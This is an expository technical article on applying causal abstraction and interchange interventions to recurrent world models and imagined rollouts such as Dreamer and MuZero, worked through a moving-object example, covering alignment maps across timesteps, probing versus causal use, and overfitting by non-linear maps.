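# Causal abstraction over time in recurrent world models and imagined rollouts

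## World models, imagined rollouts and causal abstraction

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. It takes the current situation and a chosen action and predicts the next situation. That prediction can be fed back in with another action, so the model can run for many steps without new observations from the environment. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called an imagined rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the usual reason for building such models: in robotics and driving, real trial and error is slow, costly and sometimes unsafe.

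Causal abstraction explains a neural network with a much smaller causal model that has a handful of named quantities. Researchers test the explanation by changing both the network and the model and comparing what happens. In a world model, they can use it to test whether the hundreds or thousands of numbers inside the network behave like, say, a position and a velocity. The method's standard examples are networks that process an input once, from the first layer to the last. The method is harder to apply to a rollout, because the same network runs repeatedly on its own output.

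### The Dreamer state and its two updates

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its recurrent state, from each timestep to the next. The state has to include everything needed to restart the network from that timestep. In an LSTM, a common recurrent design, it consists of both the hidden state and the cell state, and copying only one of them restarts a different computation.

Dreamer is a line of agents that learn from imagined rollouts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, which they ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its recurrent state has a deterministic part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $z_t$. A learned function $f$ computes the deterministic part from the previous state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$:

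$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The stochastic part is a set of random draws, each from a short list of categories. Where the probabilities for those draws come from depends on whether the agent can see. If it has an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, an encoder network supplies them:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

In an imagined rollout there is no observation, and a second network, the dynamics predictor, has to supply them from $h_t$ alone:

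$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The equation for $h_t$ is the same in perceiving and imagining, which differ only in the source of $z_t$. Further networks use the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

The predictor can stand in for the encoder because training makes their outputs similar. Two loss terms use the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One term, with weight 1, moves the predictor towards the encoder. The other, with weight 0.1, moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the representation easier to predict but must not empty it of information. Both terms switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training does not force a perfect match, but the match is still good enough for long predictions. Given five images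 of a maze or a walking robot and all the later actions, the model of Hafner and colleagues generates 45 further frames without seeing any of the real ones.

Experimenting on the state $(h_t, z_t)$ raises two practical problems. Since $z_t$ is random, two rollouts from the same state will diverge even without an intervention, so the experimenter must hold the random draws fixed or compare distributions of rollouts. Also, editing $h_t$ while keeping the old $z_t$ creates a pair that the network might never produce in normal operation.

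### Rollouts for training and rollouts for search

Dreamer uses its rollouts to train a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. Training starts from states that the encoder computed from stored experience. The world model and the policy network (the actor) then run forward together for 16 steps, and a further network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come beyond the last step. The learning target for each imagined state combines the predicted reward $r_t$, the critic's estimate $v_t$ and the target for the following state:

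$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t B_t, \qquad B_t = \lambda G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the target, and $B_t$ blends the next target with the critic's estimate. The factor $c_t$ is the prediction that the episode continues, $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards slightly, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. Each target includes the next one, so a wrong reward late in a rollout also changes the targets for earlier steps. The actor and critic both learn from these imagined sequences, and the critic has an additional, smaller loss on replayed real sequences.

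When Dreamer acts in the environment, Hafner and colleagues sample each action directly from the actor, without imagining future steps. The newest version, Dreamer 4, also uses imagination only to train its policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it predicts with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, instead of a recurrent network.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which instead uses its model to search before every move. A representation function turns past observations into a starting state $s^0$. A dynamics function takes a state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and a new state, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, and a prediction function predicts a policy and a value from each state. Monte Carlo tree search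 uses these functions to build a tree of possible action sequences, exploring promising branches more, and recommends a move from the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, with a model unrolled for only five steps during training.

MuZero is trained only to predict policy, value and reward. Its hidden state does not have to match the real state of the board or let a decoder reconstruct it, so the hidden state for a chess position need not represent where a bishop is. An experimenter who looks for human concepts in the hidden state is therefore testing a guess that they are there.

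The two designs also call for different experiments. Changing a state inside a MuZero search may change the move the agent plays, as may drift in its unrolled predictions, which researchers have measured directly. Changing an imagined rollout of a fully trained Dreamer changes no action, because its actions no longer depend on rollouts, so the experiment can show only how the world model predicts. Editing the state that the actor reads while acting, however, can change its actions. Even MuZero can sometimes play well without search. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found good play with a single simulation per move, when the policy network alone chooses the move.

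### A causal model of a moving object

Suppose an object moves along a line with position $x$ and constant velocity $v$, so each step adds $v$ to $x$. The outcome of interest is whether $x$ reaches 10 within 5 steps. An object that starts at $x=4$ with $v=1$ passes through 5, 6, 7 and 8 and ends at 9, so it does not reach 10.

This story is already a causal model as defined in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the current formal statement of the theory. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen value and lets the rest of the model respond. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for every unit and mechanisms determined by its weights. The question is whether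 the story's model is a faithful simplification of the network.

Position, velocity and outcome are the high-level variables. Comparing them with a network that predicts the moving object requires an alignment. The alignment assigns each high-level variable a part of the network and a function, called the alignment map, that turns the numbers in that part into a value of the variable. The explanation leaves out any part of the network that is not assigned to a high-level variable.

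Under a given alignment, the simple model $\mathcal H$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal L$ if, for every input $b$ and every relevant intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal L_{i}(b)\big) = \mathcal H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

where $\tau$ translates from the network's terms into the high-level ones. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. Or one can translate first and do the corresponding thing to the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

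The usual way to test a hypothesis about how a network computes is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The copied values come from a real run because arbitrary values would mostly put the network in conditions it never meets. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the experimenter replaces the part of the state thought to hold 1+2 with its counterpart from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4+5+3 = 12.

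In the moving-object example, swapping a velocity of 2 into the base run with $x=4$ and $v=1$ changes the simple model's positions to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which is a success. It helps to take this velocity from a source run that fails, just like the base run, such as one that starts at $x=-1$ with $v=2$ and ends at 9. Since neither original run succeeds, a network that passes this test can't have done so because the experimenter accidentally copied a "success" signal.

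Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network behaves as the high-level model predicts. With a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ drawn from a test set,

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\text{translated network output after the swap} = \text{high-level output after the swap}\big]$$

An IIA of 1 means that the simple model got every tested swap right. Lower scores need more careful interpretation than they often get, partly because a swap that does nothing can still count as correct. For example, if the object starts at $x=9$, it reaches 10 with either velocity. Geiger, Lu and colleagues dealt with this by computing their success rates only over interventions that changed the output label. An average can also hide a rare but total failure, and the 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues allows other summaries, including the largest discrepancy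 over all interventions.

IIA concerns abstraction error, the gap between the simple model and the network. Model error is the gap between the network's predictions and the real environment, and Oh warns that it can accumulate over an imagined rollout and bias the agent's decisions. Abstraction error can be zero even when model error is large. For example, if friction stops the real object at 7 but the network computes exactly "add $v$ to $x$" and predicts 14, the simple model explains the network perfectly even though the network's prediction is wrong.

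### Distributed alignment search

So far the swap has assumed that velocity sits in some identifiable set of units. Usually it doesn't. A network can spread one variable over many units and let each unit take part in several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this case. The idea is to rotate the state into a new coordinate system, swap some of the new coordinates, and rotate back:

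$$s' = R^{-1}\big((I-P)\,R\,s_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,s_{\text{source}}\big)$$

$R$ is a rotation matrix, and $P$ keeps the coordinates that should hold the variable and sets the others to zero. The matrix $I-P$ does the opposite, so the base run keeps everything except the swapped part. To find $R$, the researcher freezes the network and the high-level model and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's output after a swap matches the high-level model's output as often as possible. The researcher still chooses how many coordinates to swap and where to look for the variable.

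A toy network in the same paper shows why rotation is needed. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, replacing the base's first hidden unit with the source's gives units of 0.60 and 0.94. The result is −0.26, so the network outputs "false" where the high-level model outputs "true". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives units of 0.60 and 1.28. The result is then 0.08 and the output is "true", so the first swap failed because it used the wrong coordinates, even though the high-level model was correct.

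A network was trained to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. For a model that first computes whether each pair is equal, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of units. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

Two other experiments by Geiger and colleagues give reasons for caution about high IIA. In the first, they ran DAS on untrained, random networks, which have no algorithm to find. The search failed in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high IIA in a very wide network is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and an untrained network is a useful comparison. In the second, they found a part of a language model's state that seemed to hold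 the relation between two words (whether "dog" entails "mammal", for instance), with perfect IIA. But that part split almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so the network had stored the two words side by side rather than their relation.

The same problem arises with predicted outcomes. A set of coordinates that controls whether the network predicts success might encode only success or failure, or it might encode $x$ and $v$. Either way, swapping in the source run's values gives the base run the source run's predicted outcome, so checking the success prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Checking the predicted final position does, because it changes if the swap carried $x$ and $v$ and stays the same if the swap carried only success or failure.

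### Reading a variable and using it

Probing takes less work than these methods. A researcher trains a small model, often just a weighted sum, to predict a variable from the network's state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove the point with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit computes $i+j$, another computes $i+j+k$, and a third copies $k$. The output copies the second unit, so a probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit even though changing that unit cannot affect the output.

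Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found that models trained to predict physical systems encode much information that their predictions don't use. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then overwrote the energy direction with its value from another state, ran the network one step, and checked whether the prediction followed the substituted energy. The correlation was −0.01. In recurrent and transformer models, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 and the correlation was 0.02.

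When Liao and Cao trained a new readout on the same frozen features to report the pendulum's turning point, which depends on energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. The direction is therefore usable, but the next-state predictor does not need it. The zero result warrants a little caution because, as Liao and Cao point out, overwriting one direction leaves any duplicate copies of the variable intact, so the test can miss some use.

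Recurrent reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes read features of the solution with about 90% accuracy at the final step, but removing the probes' directions on Sudoku and maze problems changed behaviour little, about as much as removing random directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the reverse mismatch, in vision transformers that count objects. Replacing the internal vectors for the objects in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes could decode little count information there. In the final layer, probes read the count well but replacing the vectors had no effect, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would have led to the wrong one.

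Probes are still useful because the directions they find are a natural first guess for an alignment, which an interchange intervention can then test.

### A variable without a single place

In a single forward pass, the researcher can give each high-level variable one place: this layer, these coordinates. In a rollout of the moving object there are six states, the starting one and one after each step, and the outcome depends on all of them in turn. With $t$ steps done, the object will succeed if

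$$x_t + (5-t)\,v_t \ge 10$$

In the base run, the left side changes from 4+5 at the start to 7+2 after three steps and 9+0 at the end, while the verdict stays the same throughout.

A network could produce that verdict by working out "fail" at the start and carrying it unchanged, by recomputing it at each step from the current $x$ and $v$, or by carrying it and updating it when new information arrives. If an experimenter swaps in "success" after two steps, a network that carries the verdict will end the rollout predicting success, while one that recomputes it will restore "fail" at the next step. Low IIA at that step could therefore mean that the explanation is false, or that it is true and the experimenter edited a temporary copy. Testing only the next step doesn't resolve this, because a carried verdict may have no visible effect until the network reads it at the end.

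An intervention on velocity must specify the time step, even though velocity otherwise stays constant. Swapping in $v=2$ before the first step takes the object to 14, while the same swap before the last step takes it to 10. Both results count as success, so a test that checks only for success can't distinguish the two interventions.

The theory allows for repeated variables. Geiger and colleagues model a sorting algorithm with a separate variable for each list position at each pass, then merge the passes so that a single variable holds a position's entire history. The merged variables depend on one another in a cycle, and setting one of them means setting its whole history. A one-shot edit changes the state at one timestep and then lets the network run untouched, so it sets only one moment of that history. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned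 World Models* (2026) therefore requires such an edit not only to change the readout but also to start the intended trajectory, which the world model then continues by itself. Researchers have proposed several ways to match one variable to states at many timesteps, and they disagree about which moments of the rollout should count as the variable.

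## Matching one high-level variable to states at many timesteps

Let $s_0$ to $s_5$ be the six recurrent states in the five-step rollout of the moving object. Each state after the first depends on the previous state and the action:

$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k, a_k)$$

The network applies the same function $F$ at every timestep, but an experimenter can treat each state as a separate node in a causal model, with an arrow from each node to the next. Unrolling the network this way lets the experimenter intervene on the state at each timestep separately.

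Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, provide a notation for such interventions. In a temporal structural equation model, each variable's next value depends on the previous values of the variables, and every intervention specifies when it applies. $Y(n) \leftarrow y$ sets $Y$ to $y$ at step $n$ and leaves its mechanism unchanged at all other steps. One intervention can also set the same variable at several steps. Boeken and Mooij (2024), in *Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, instead allow a variable whose value is a whole segment of a trajectory. The modeller chooses the segments and can, for example, treat the starting value as one variable and everything after it as another.

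"Velocity" in a high-level model could correspond to the low-level state at one timestep, to the state at every timestep separately, or to the states over a span of timesteps taken together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a high-level model can match a low-level one under every corresponding intervention and still leave open which low-level states each of its variables corresponds to.

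### A direction that changes at every step

Suppose a network stores the moving object's position $x$ and velocity $v$ as two plain numbers and adds $v$ to $x$ at each step. After $k$ of the five steps, the final position will be

$$x_k + (5-k)\,v_k = (1,\;5-k)\cdot(x_k,\,v_k)$$

An experimenter can read the outcome from the state at step $k$ along the direction $(1, 5-k)$. The weight on velocity falls from five times the weight on position at the start to zero at the end. This turns the direction by 79 degrees over the rollout, while the directions for position and velocity stay fixed at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

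Using the direction from the wrong step gives wrong answers. The base run starts at $x=4$ with $v=1$, reaches the state $(7,1)$ after three steps, and ends at 9, short of the 10 required for success. Applied to the state after three steps, the correct direction for that step, $(1,2)$, gives 9, while the direction from the start, $(1,5)$, gives 12 and so wrongly predicts success.

The direction of an edit can also change over time. If the experimenter adds 1 to the initial velocity, then after $k$ steps the position is $k$ higher and the velocity 1 higher than in the unedited run, so the edit has changed from $(0,1)$ to $(k,1)$.

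| Steps done, $k$ | Direction that reads the outcome | Velocity edit by now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5) | (0, 1) | 5 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 5 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (5, 1) | 5 |

The product is constant for a simple reason. Write the update as a matrix $A$, the final readout as $w_5=(1,0)$ and the original edit as $e_0=(0,1)$. The readout at step $k$ is the final readout carried back through the remaining $5-k$ steps, and the edit at step $k$ is the original edit carried forward through $k$ steps:

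$$w_k\cdot e_k = (w_5A^{5-k})(A^k e_0) = w_5A^5e_0 = 5$$

By the end, the difference between the two runs has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the original edit. Someone who tracked the original direction might conclude that the edit had mostly turned into something else, although its effect on the outcome is exactly the same as at the start. Edits in trained networks may not move this neatly, so researchers measure how they move.

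### Four alignments for a rollout

The simplest alignment uses one map at every step. It assumes that the network keeps the variable in the same coordinates, which is plausible because the same weights process the state each time. A shared map works for position and velocity in the example. It fails for the outcome unless the network stores the outcome separately or counts the remaining steps. If the state includes such a count $c$, the formula $x+cv$ is the same at every step, but it multiplies $c$ by $v$, which are both parts of the state, so no rotation can isolate it. Evidence against a shared map would be separate maps, each just as simple, that pass interchange interventions at the steps where the shared map fails.

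Giving each step its own map assumes only that the variable is present at every step in some form. Six directions then represent the outcome exactly. This alignment is hard to refute because the experimenter has to find a step at which no permitted map works. In a stricter test, the experimenter edits the state at step 2 with that step's map, runs the network for one step, and reads the result with the map for step 3. The directions $(1,3)$ for step 2 and $(1,2)$ for step 3 pass this test. Adding 1 to the velocity raises the first reading by 3. One step later, the difference between the runs is $(1,1)$, which also raises the second reading by 3. Maps fitted one step at a time may each control the final output and still fail this test.

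A third option matches one variable to a block of states. This is the natural reading of constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable stands for its own group of low-level variables. According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), grouping makes sense only if the grouped variables "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. In their sorting model, Geiger and colleagues merge each list position's whole history into one variable, then replace each history with the value it settles on. This removes the cycle among the merged variables and leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. The replacement works because further passes leave a sorted list unchanged. In the moving-object example, velocity and the verdict also each settle on one value, but position keeps changing, so no single value can stand for its history in this way.

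A block that doesn't settle needs some other summary. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, find the right one for a simple system with random noise $E$, in which $X$ influences $Y$ but not the reverse:

$$X_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + E^X_t, \qquad Y_{t+1} = \beta X_t + \gamma Y_t + E^Y_t$$

One might hope to replace the two series with just two variables and one arrow. But observing that the current $X$ is one unit higher goes with a $Y$ that is $\alpha\beta/(1-\alpha\gamma)$ higher on average, whereas holding $X$ one unit higher at every step raises $Y$ by $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, these come to 0.67 and 2. They differ because the observation concerns one moment and the intervention concerns all of them. Janzing and colleagues remove the mismatch by using a weighted sum of past values as the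 high-level variable:

$$X_f = \beta\,(X_{t-1} + \gamma X_{t-2} + \gamma^2 X_{t-3} + \dots)$$

The individual values affect $Y_t$ only through this sum, so we can talk about intervening on $X_f$ without saying how each value is set. The weights are specific to one $Y_t$, much as the direction $(1,5-k)$ is specific to one deadline.

The same thing happens in the moving-object example if the experimenter sets the velocity separately at each step. The velocities 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 both take the object from 4 to 10, so their sum is a good summary for predicting the final position, but not for predicting the position after two steps, which is 7 in the first case and 6 in the second. Two settings of a block that have the same summary but different effects are enough to refute a block alignment.

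The fourth alignment fixes the map at one step and uses the network's dynamics to determine the maps at the others. If $\tau_5$ reads the outcome from the last state, the value at step $k$ is what $\tau_5$ would give if the network ran from that step to the end with specified actions. After choosing $\tau_5$, the researcher has nothing left to fit. However, a map carried back in this way predicts the network's final output by definition, so a correct prediction is no evidence for it. The claim that a carried map is simple can still be false. In a linear network, the map is a single direction at each step. In a non-linear network, the direction can depend on the current state and the coming actions, so two runs may need different directions at the same step. A carried map can also lack closure, meaning that its next value depends on more than the current high-level values and the action.

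*Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) gives an extreme case of a moving alignment by encoding a simple computer, which reads and writes symbols on a bounded tape, as a temporal structural equation model. The model's variables store the tape relative to the machine's read-write head, so when the head moves right, the stored tape shifts left. Let the offset $o_t$ be the number of the head's past moves right minus its past moves left. The symbol in tape cell $k$ is then in variable $X_{k-o_t}$, so at an offset of 3, cell 5 is in $X_2$. Two runs can have different offsets at the same timestep, so matching cell 5 to a fixed variable would fail even with a separate map for each timestep. A single, more complicated map could work if it located each cell by counting from the marker at the tape's left end.

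### Several ways to "set the outcome to success"

The alignment defines how to read a variable from the network's state. To intervene on the variable, the experimenter also has to choose a change to that state, and many different changes can give an outcome variable the same value. In the base run, adding either 5 to $x$ or 1 to $v$ at the start moves the final position from 9 to 14.

| Edit at the start | Positions from start to step 5 | Position if the run continues to step 6 |
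|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Add 5 to $x$ | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 15 |
| Add 1 to $v$ | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 16 |

The first edit moves the object to 10 after one step, and the second does so after three. A high-level model that contains only the final position correctly represents both edits as the same intervention. If the model also includes the time of arrival or the position at step 6, "set the final position to 14" no longer has a definite effect.

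Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a medical example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results on whether raising it was harmful. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets that raise the total equally can therefore have opposite effects if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL.

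Their definition of an exact transformation rules out such cases. It requires a map $\tau$ from low-level to high-level states and a second map $\omega$ from low-level to high-level interventions, such that

$$\tau\big(\mathbb P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = \mathbb P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

Here $\mathbb P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}$ is the distribution of low-level states after intervention $i$, and the right side is the distribution the high-level model predicts. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their high-level translations.

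The order requirement can rule out using a single high-level variable for the whole history of velocity in a rollout. Suppose one intervention sets velocity to 2 at the start, and a second does the same but also sets it back to 1 after three steps. The second intervention contains the first, but they translate to incompatible values of the single variable, (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), so the transformation can't be exact if the experimenter allows both. Either the high-level model needs a separate variable for each step, or the experimenter has to allow fewer interventions.

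*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) states the corresponding condition for linear systems. Every change the experimenter may make to the low-level quantities must change the outcome by $b$ times as much as it changes the high-level variable, with the same $b$ each time. Otherwise an intervention on that variable has no definite effect. If any change is allowed, each low-level quantity's effect on the outcome must be proportional to its weight in the high-level variable. In the moving-object example, the final position weights the starting position and velocity by $(1,5)$, and the position at step 6 weights them by $(1,6)$. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so no single $b$ works for every change. If the experimenter edits only the starting velocity, $b=1.2$ works, and if the experimenter edits only the starting position, $b=1$ works.

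Restricting interventions may not solve the problem for high-level causes in general. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that, in ordinary talk about such causes, the effect often depends so heavily on how the change is made that even a weak consistency condition is hard to find. A network is an easier case because the experimenter controls every number and can specify the edit exactly.

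An interchange intervention implicitly determines how the state changes. If the experimenter copies the velocity from another run, only the velocity is edited. If distributed alignment search finds the outcome direction $(1,5)$ at the start and swaps the coordinate along it, the state moves along $(1,5)$. Raising the final position by 5 then means adding about 0.19 to $x$ and 0.96 to $v$. One step before the end, where the direction is $(1,1)$, the same procedure adds 2.5 to each. The two swaps have the same name and final effect, but they change position and velocity by different amounts, and the mixture would change again if the network stored velocity in different units. It is safer to intervene on position and velocity and only read the outcome. If the hypothesis is that the network stores a separate verdict, the swap should change that verdict and leave the predicted positions unchanged.

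### Repeated edits, actions and random draws

Even an edit with a definite direction leaves three choices open. The first is whether to change the value once or hold it at every step. For velocity in the example, this choice makes no difference, because the network preserves whatever value it receives. For position, holding the value turns a success into a failure. Setting $x$ to 9 once, at the start, leads to 14, while holding it at 9 through the last step leaves it at 9.

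In other systems, only a repeated intervention works. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a drug that cures a patient only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. An experimenter who tested only isolated doses would conclude that the drug does nothing. In a network, holding a value across timesteps tests whether later computations use it, while a one-shot edit also tests whether the network maintains it. If holding the value changes the prediction but a one-shot edit doesn't, the network probably recomputes the value at each step.

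The experimenter must also decide whether to replay the actions from the base run or let the policy choose new ones in response to the edited state. Replaying them ensures that any difference comes from the world model alone. In causal terms this is a larger intervention, which sets the state once and the action at every later step. If the policy chooses new actions, it might brake from 2 back to 1 after the first step. The velocity edit would then take the object through 6, 7, 8 and 9 to 10 instead of 14. A high-level model that adds $v$ to $x$ but leaves out braking would get this wrong even if it described the world model perfectly. The drawback of replaying actions is that the policy might never take them from the edited state, and the world model's training data may include few similar cases.

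The last choice is whether to use the same random draws in the original and edited rollouts of a world model such as Dreamer. Suppose each step added an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the object's position. The final positions in two separate rollouts would then differ by noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so an edit that shifts the final position by 5 would be hard to detect from a single pair. Using the same draws in both rollouts removes this noise, leaving a difference of exactly 5, and shows what would have happened in this particular rollout. Fresh draws show how the edit changes the distribution of rollouts, which is the comparison Rubenstein and colleagues use in their definition.

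The error measure has to match the type of system. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses a pointwise distance, such as squared error, for deterministic systems and a distance between distributions for random ones. In Dreamer, rollouts should share the underlying random numbers rather than the sampled categories, because the edit can change the probabilities from which the network draws those categories. Copying the categories from the base run would overwrite part of the state at every step and could undo the edit.

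### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The maps so far have been simple, mostly single directions in the state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) keeps the procedure of distributed alignment search but allows any invertible function in place of the rotation. It proves that, under five assumptions, such maps can align any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves.

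The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text and digital images. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must have room to match the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Because the state still identifies the input, an invertible map can work like a huge lookup table in which every swap produces a state with the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

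Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, IIA was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones when the map was a rotation, but this drop vanished with a flexible non-linear map. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show where the network holds the two comparisons. Flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80% in randomly initialised networks.

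Further experiments used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task that requires working out who received something. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a near-perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

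This result has limits. One proposed algorithm for the object task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small, so training may not find a perfect map even when one exists. In the language-model test, the maps generalised to new sentences but not to new names, as IIA was low for names absent from the training set.

The theorem gives each layer its own map. Each timestep in an unrolled recurrent network is a layer, so the theorem covers the use of a separate map at each step. For a 16-step rollout, the researcher has 16 lookup tables to fill instead of one, and nothing requires the tables to define the variable the same way. The assumption that no information disappears can fail in a network that loses information about its starting state. It holds in the moving-object example because the update is always reversible.

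The theorem does not prove that one map shared across timesteps can always do the same. But when the state contains a clock, or the states at different steps never overlap, a flexible shared map can identify the timestep from the state and apply a different rule at each one. Sharing the map is therefore a real constraint only if the map is also simple.

### Restricting and testing the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the need for some restriction explicit by defining implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't think linearity is always the right choice. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the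 symbol's place in the sequence. A rotation can't separate the two, so a search limited to linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how this happens when one direction in the state separates the inputs by some property and another, unrelated direction controls the output. A linear map can link the two, so that a swap turns a difference along the first into a change along the second. The network then behaves as if the property controlled the output, although it doesn't make that connection by itself. They prove that this is possible for invertible linear maps when the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

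One of their experiments tests two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The supposed variable is the carry, so swapping in "no carry" should change the answer to 27+64 from 91 to 81. A rotation alone could not align this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates could. When the team deleted those two coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before, which suggests that it hardly used them. The small drop isn't conclusive, since language models can compensate for missing parts, but the plot of the two coordinates supported the same reading, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

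This kind of error has more chances to occur in a rollout. Suppose the state keeps a trace of the starting image that the network doesn't use but that distinguishes successful runs from failures. A separate linear map at each step could tie that trace to whatever direction then controls the outcome, $(1,5)$ at the start and $(1,1)$ near the end. The swaps would succeed at every step even though the network had no stored verdict on the outcome. Deleting the trace and checking whether ordinary predictions get worse would help expose the error.

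Testing on unseen steps addresses the extra freedom more directly. The researcher fits the alignment on steps 0 to 3, say, and evaluates it on steps 4 and 5, preferably with new starting states as well. A shared map for velocity makes predictions for those steps without refitting, whereas separate maps make none because each new step needs its own fit. If an outcome's direction really does change, the researcher can fit a rule for the change instead of a list of directions. In the example, the directions $(1,5)$, $(1,4)$, $(1,3)$ and $(1,2)$ at steps 0 to 3 imply $(1,1)$ at step 4, and an interchange intervention at that step can show that the rule is wrong.

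## When a summary of the state can be run forward, and how its error grows

An alignment map turns each recurrent state into a few high-level values. To explain a whole rollout with those values, a researcher needs a simple model that computes the next values from the present ones without going back to the network. Let $\tau$ be the alignment map, $F$ the network's update and $G$ the update of the high-level model. The requirement is

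$$\tau\big(F(s,a)\big) = G\big(\tau(s),a\big)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$ that the explanation covers. One can update the network and then read the variable, or read the variable and then update the high-level model, and the answer has to be the same. A summary that meets this condition has closure: its next value depends only on its present value and the action.

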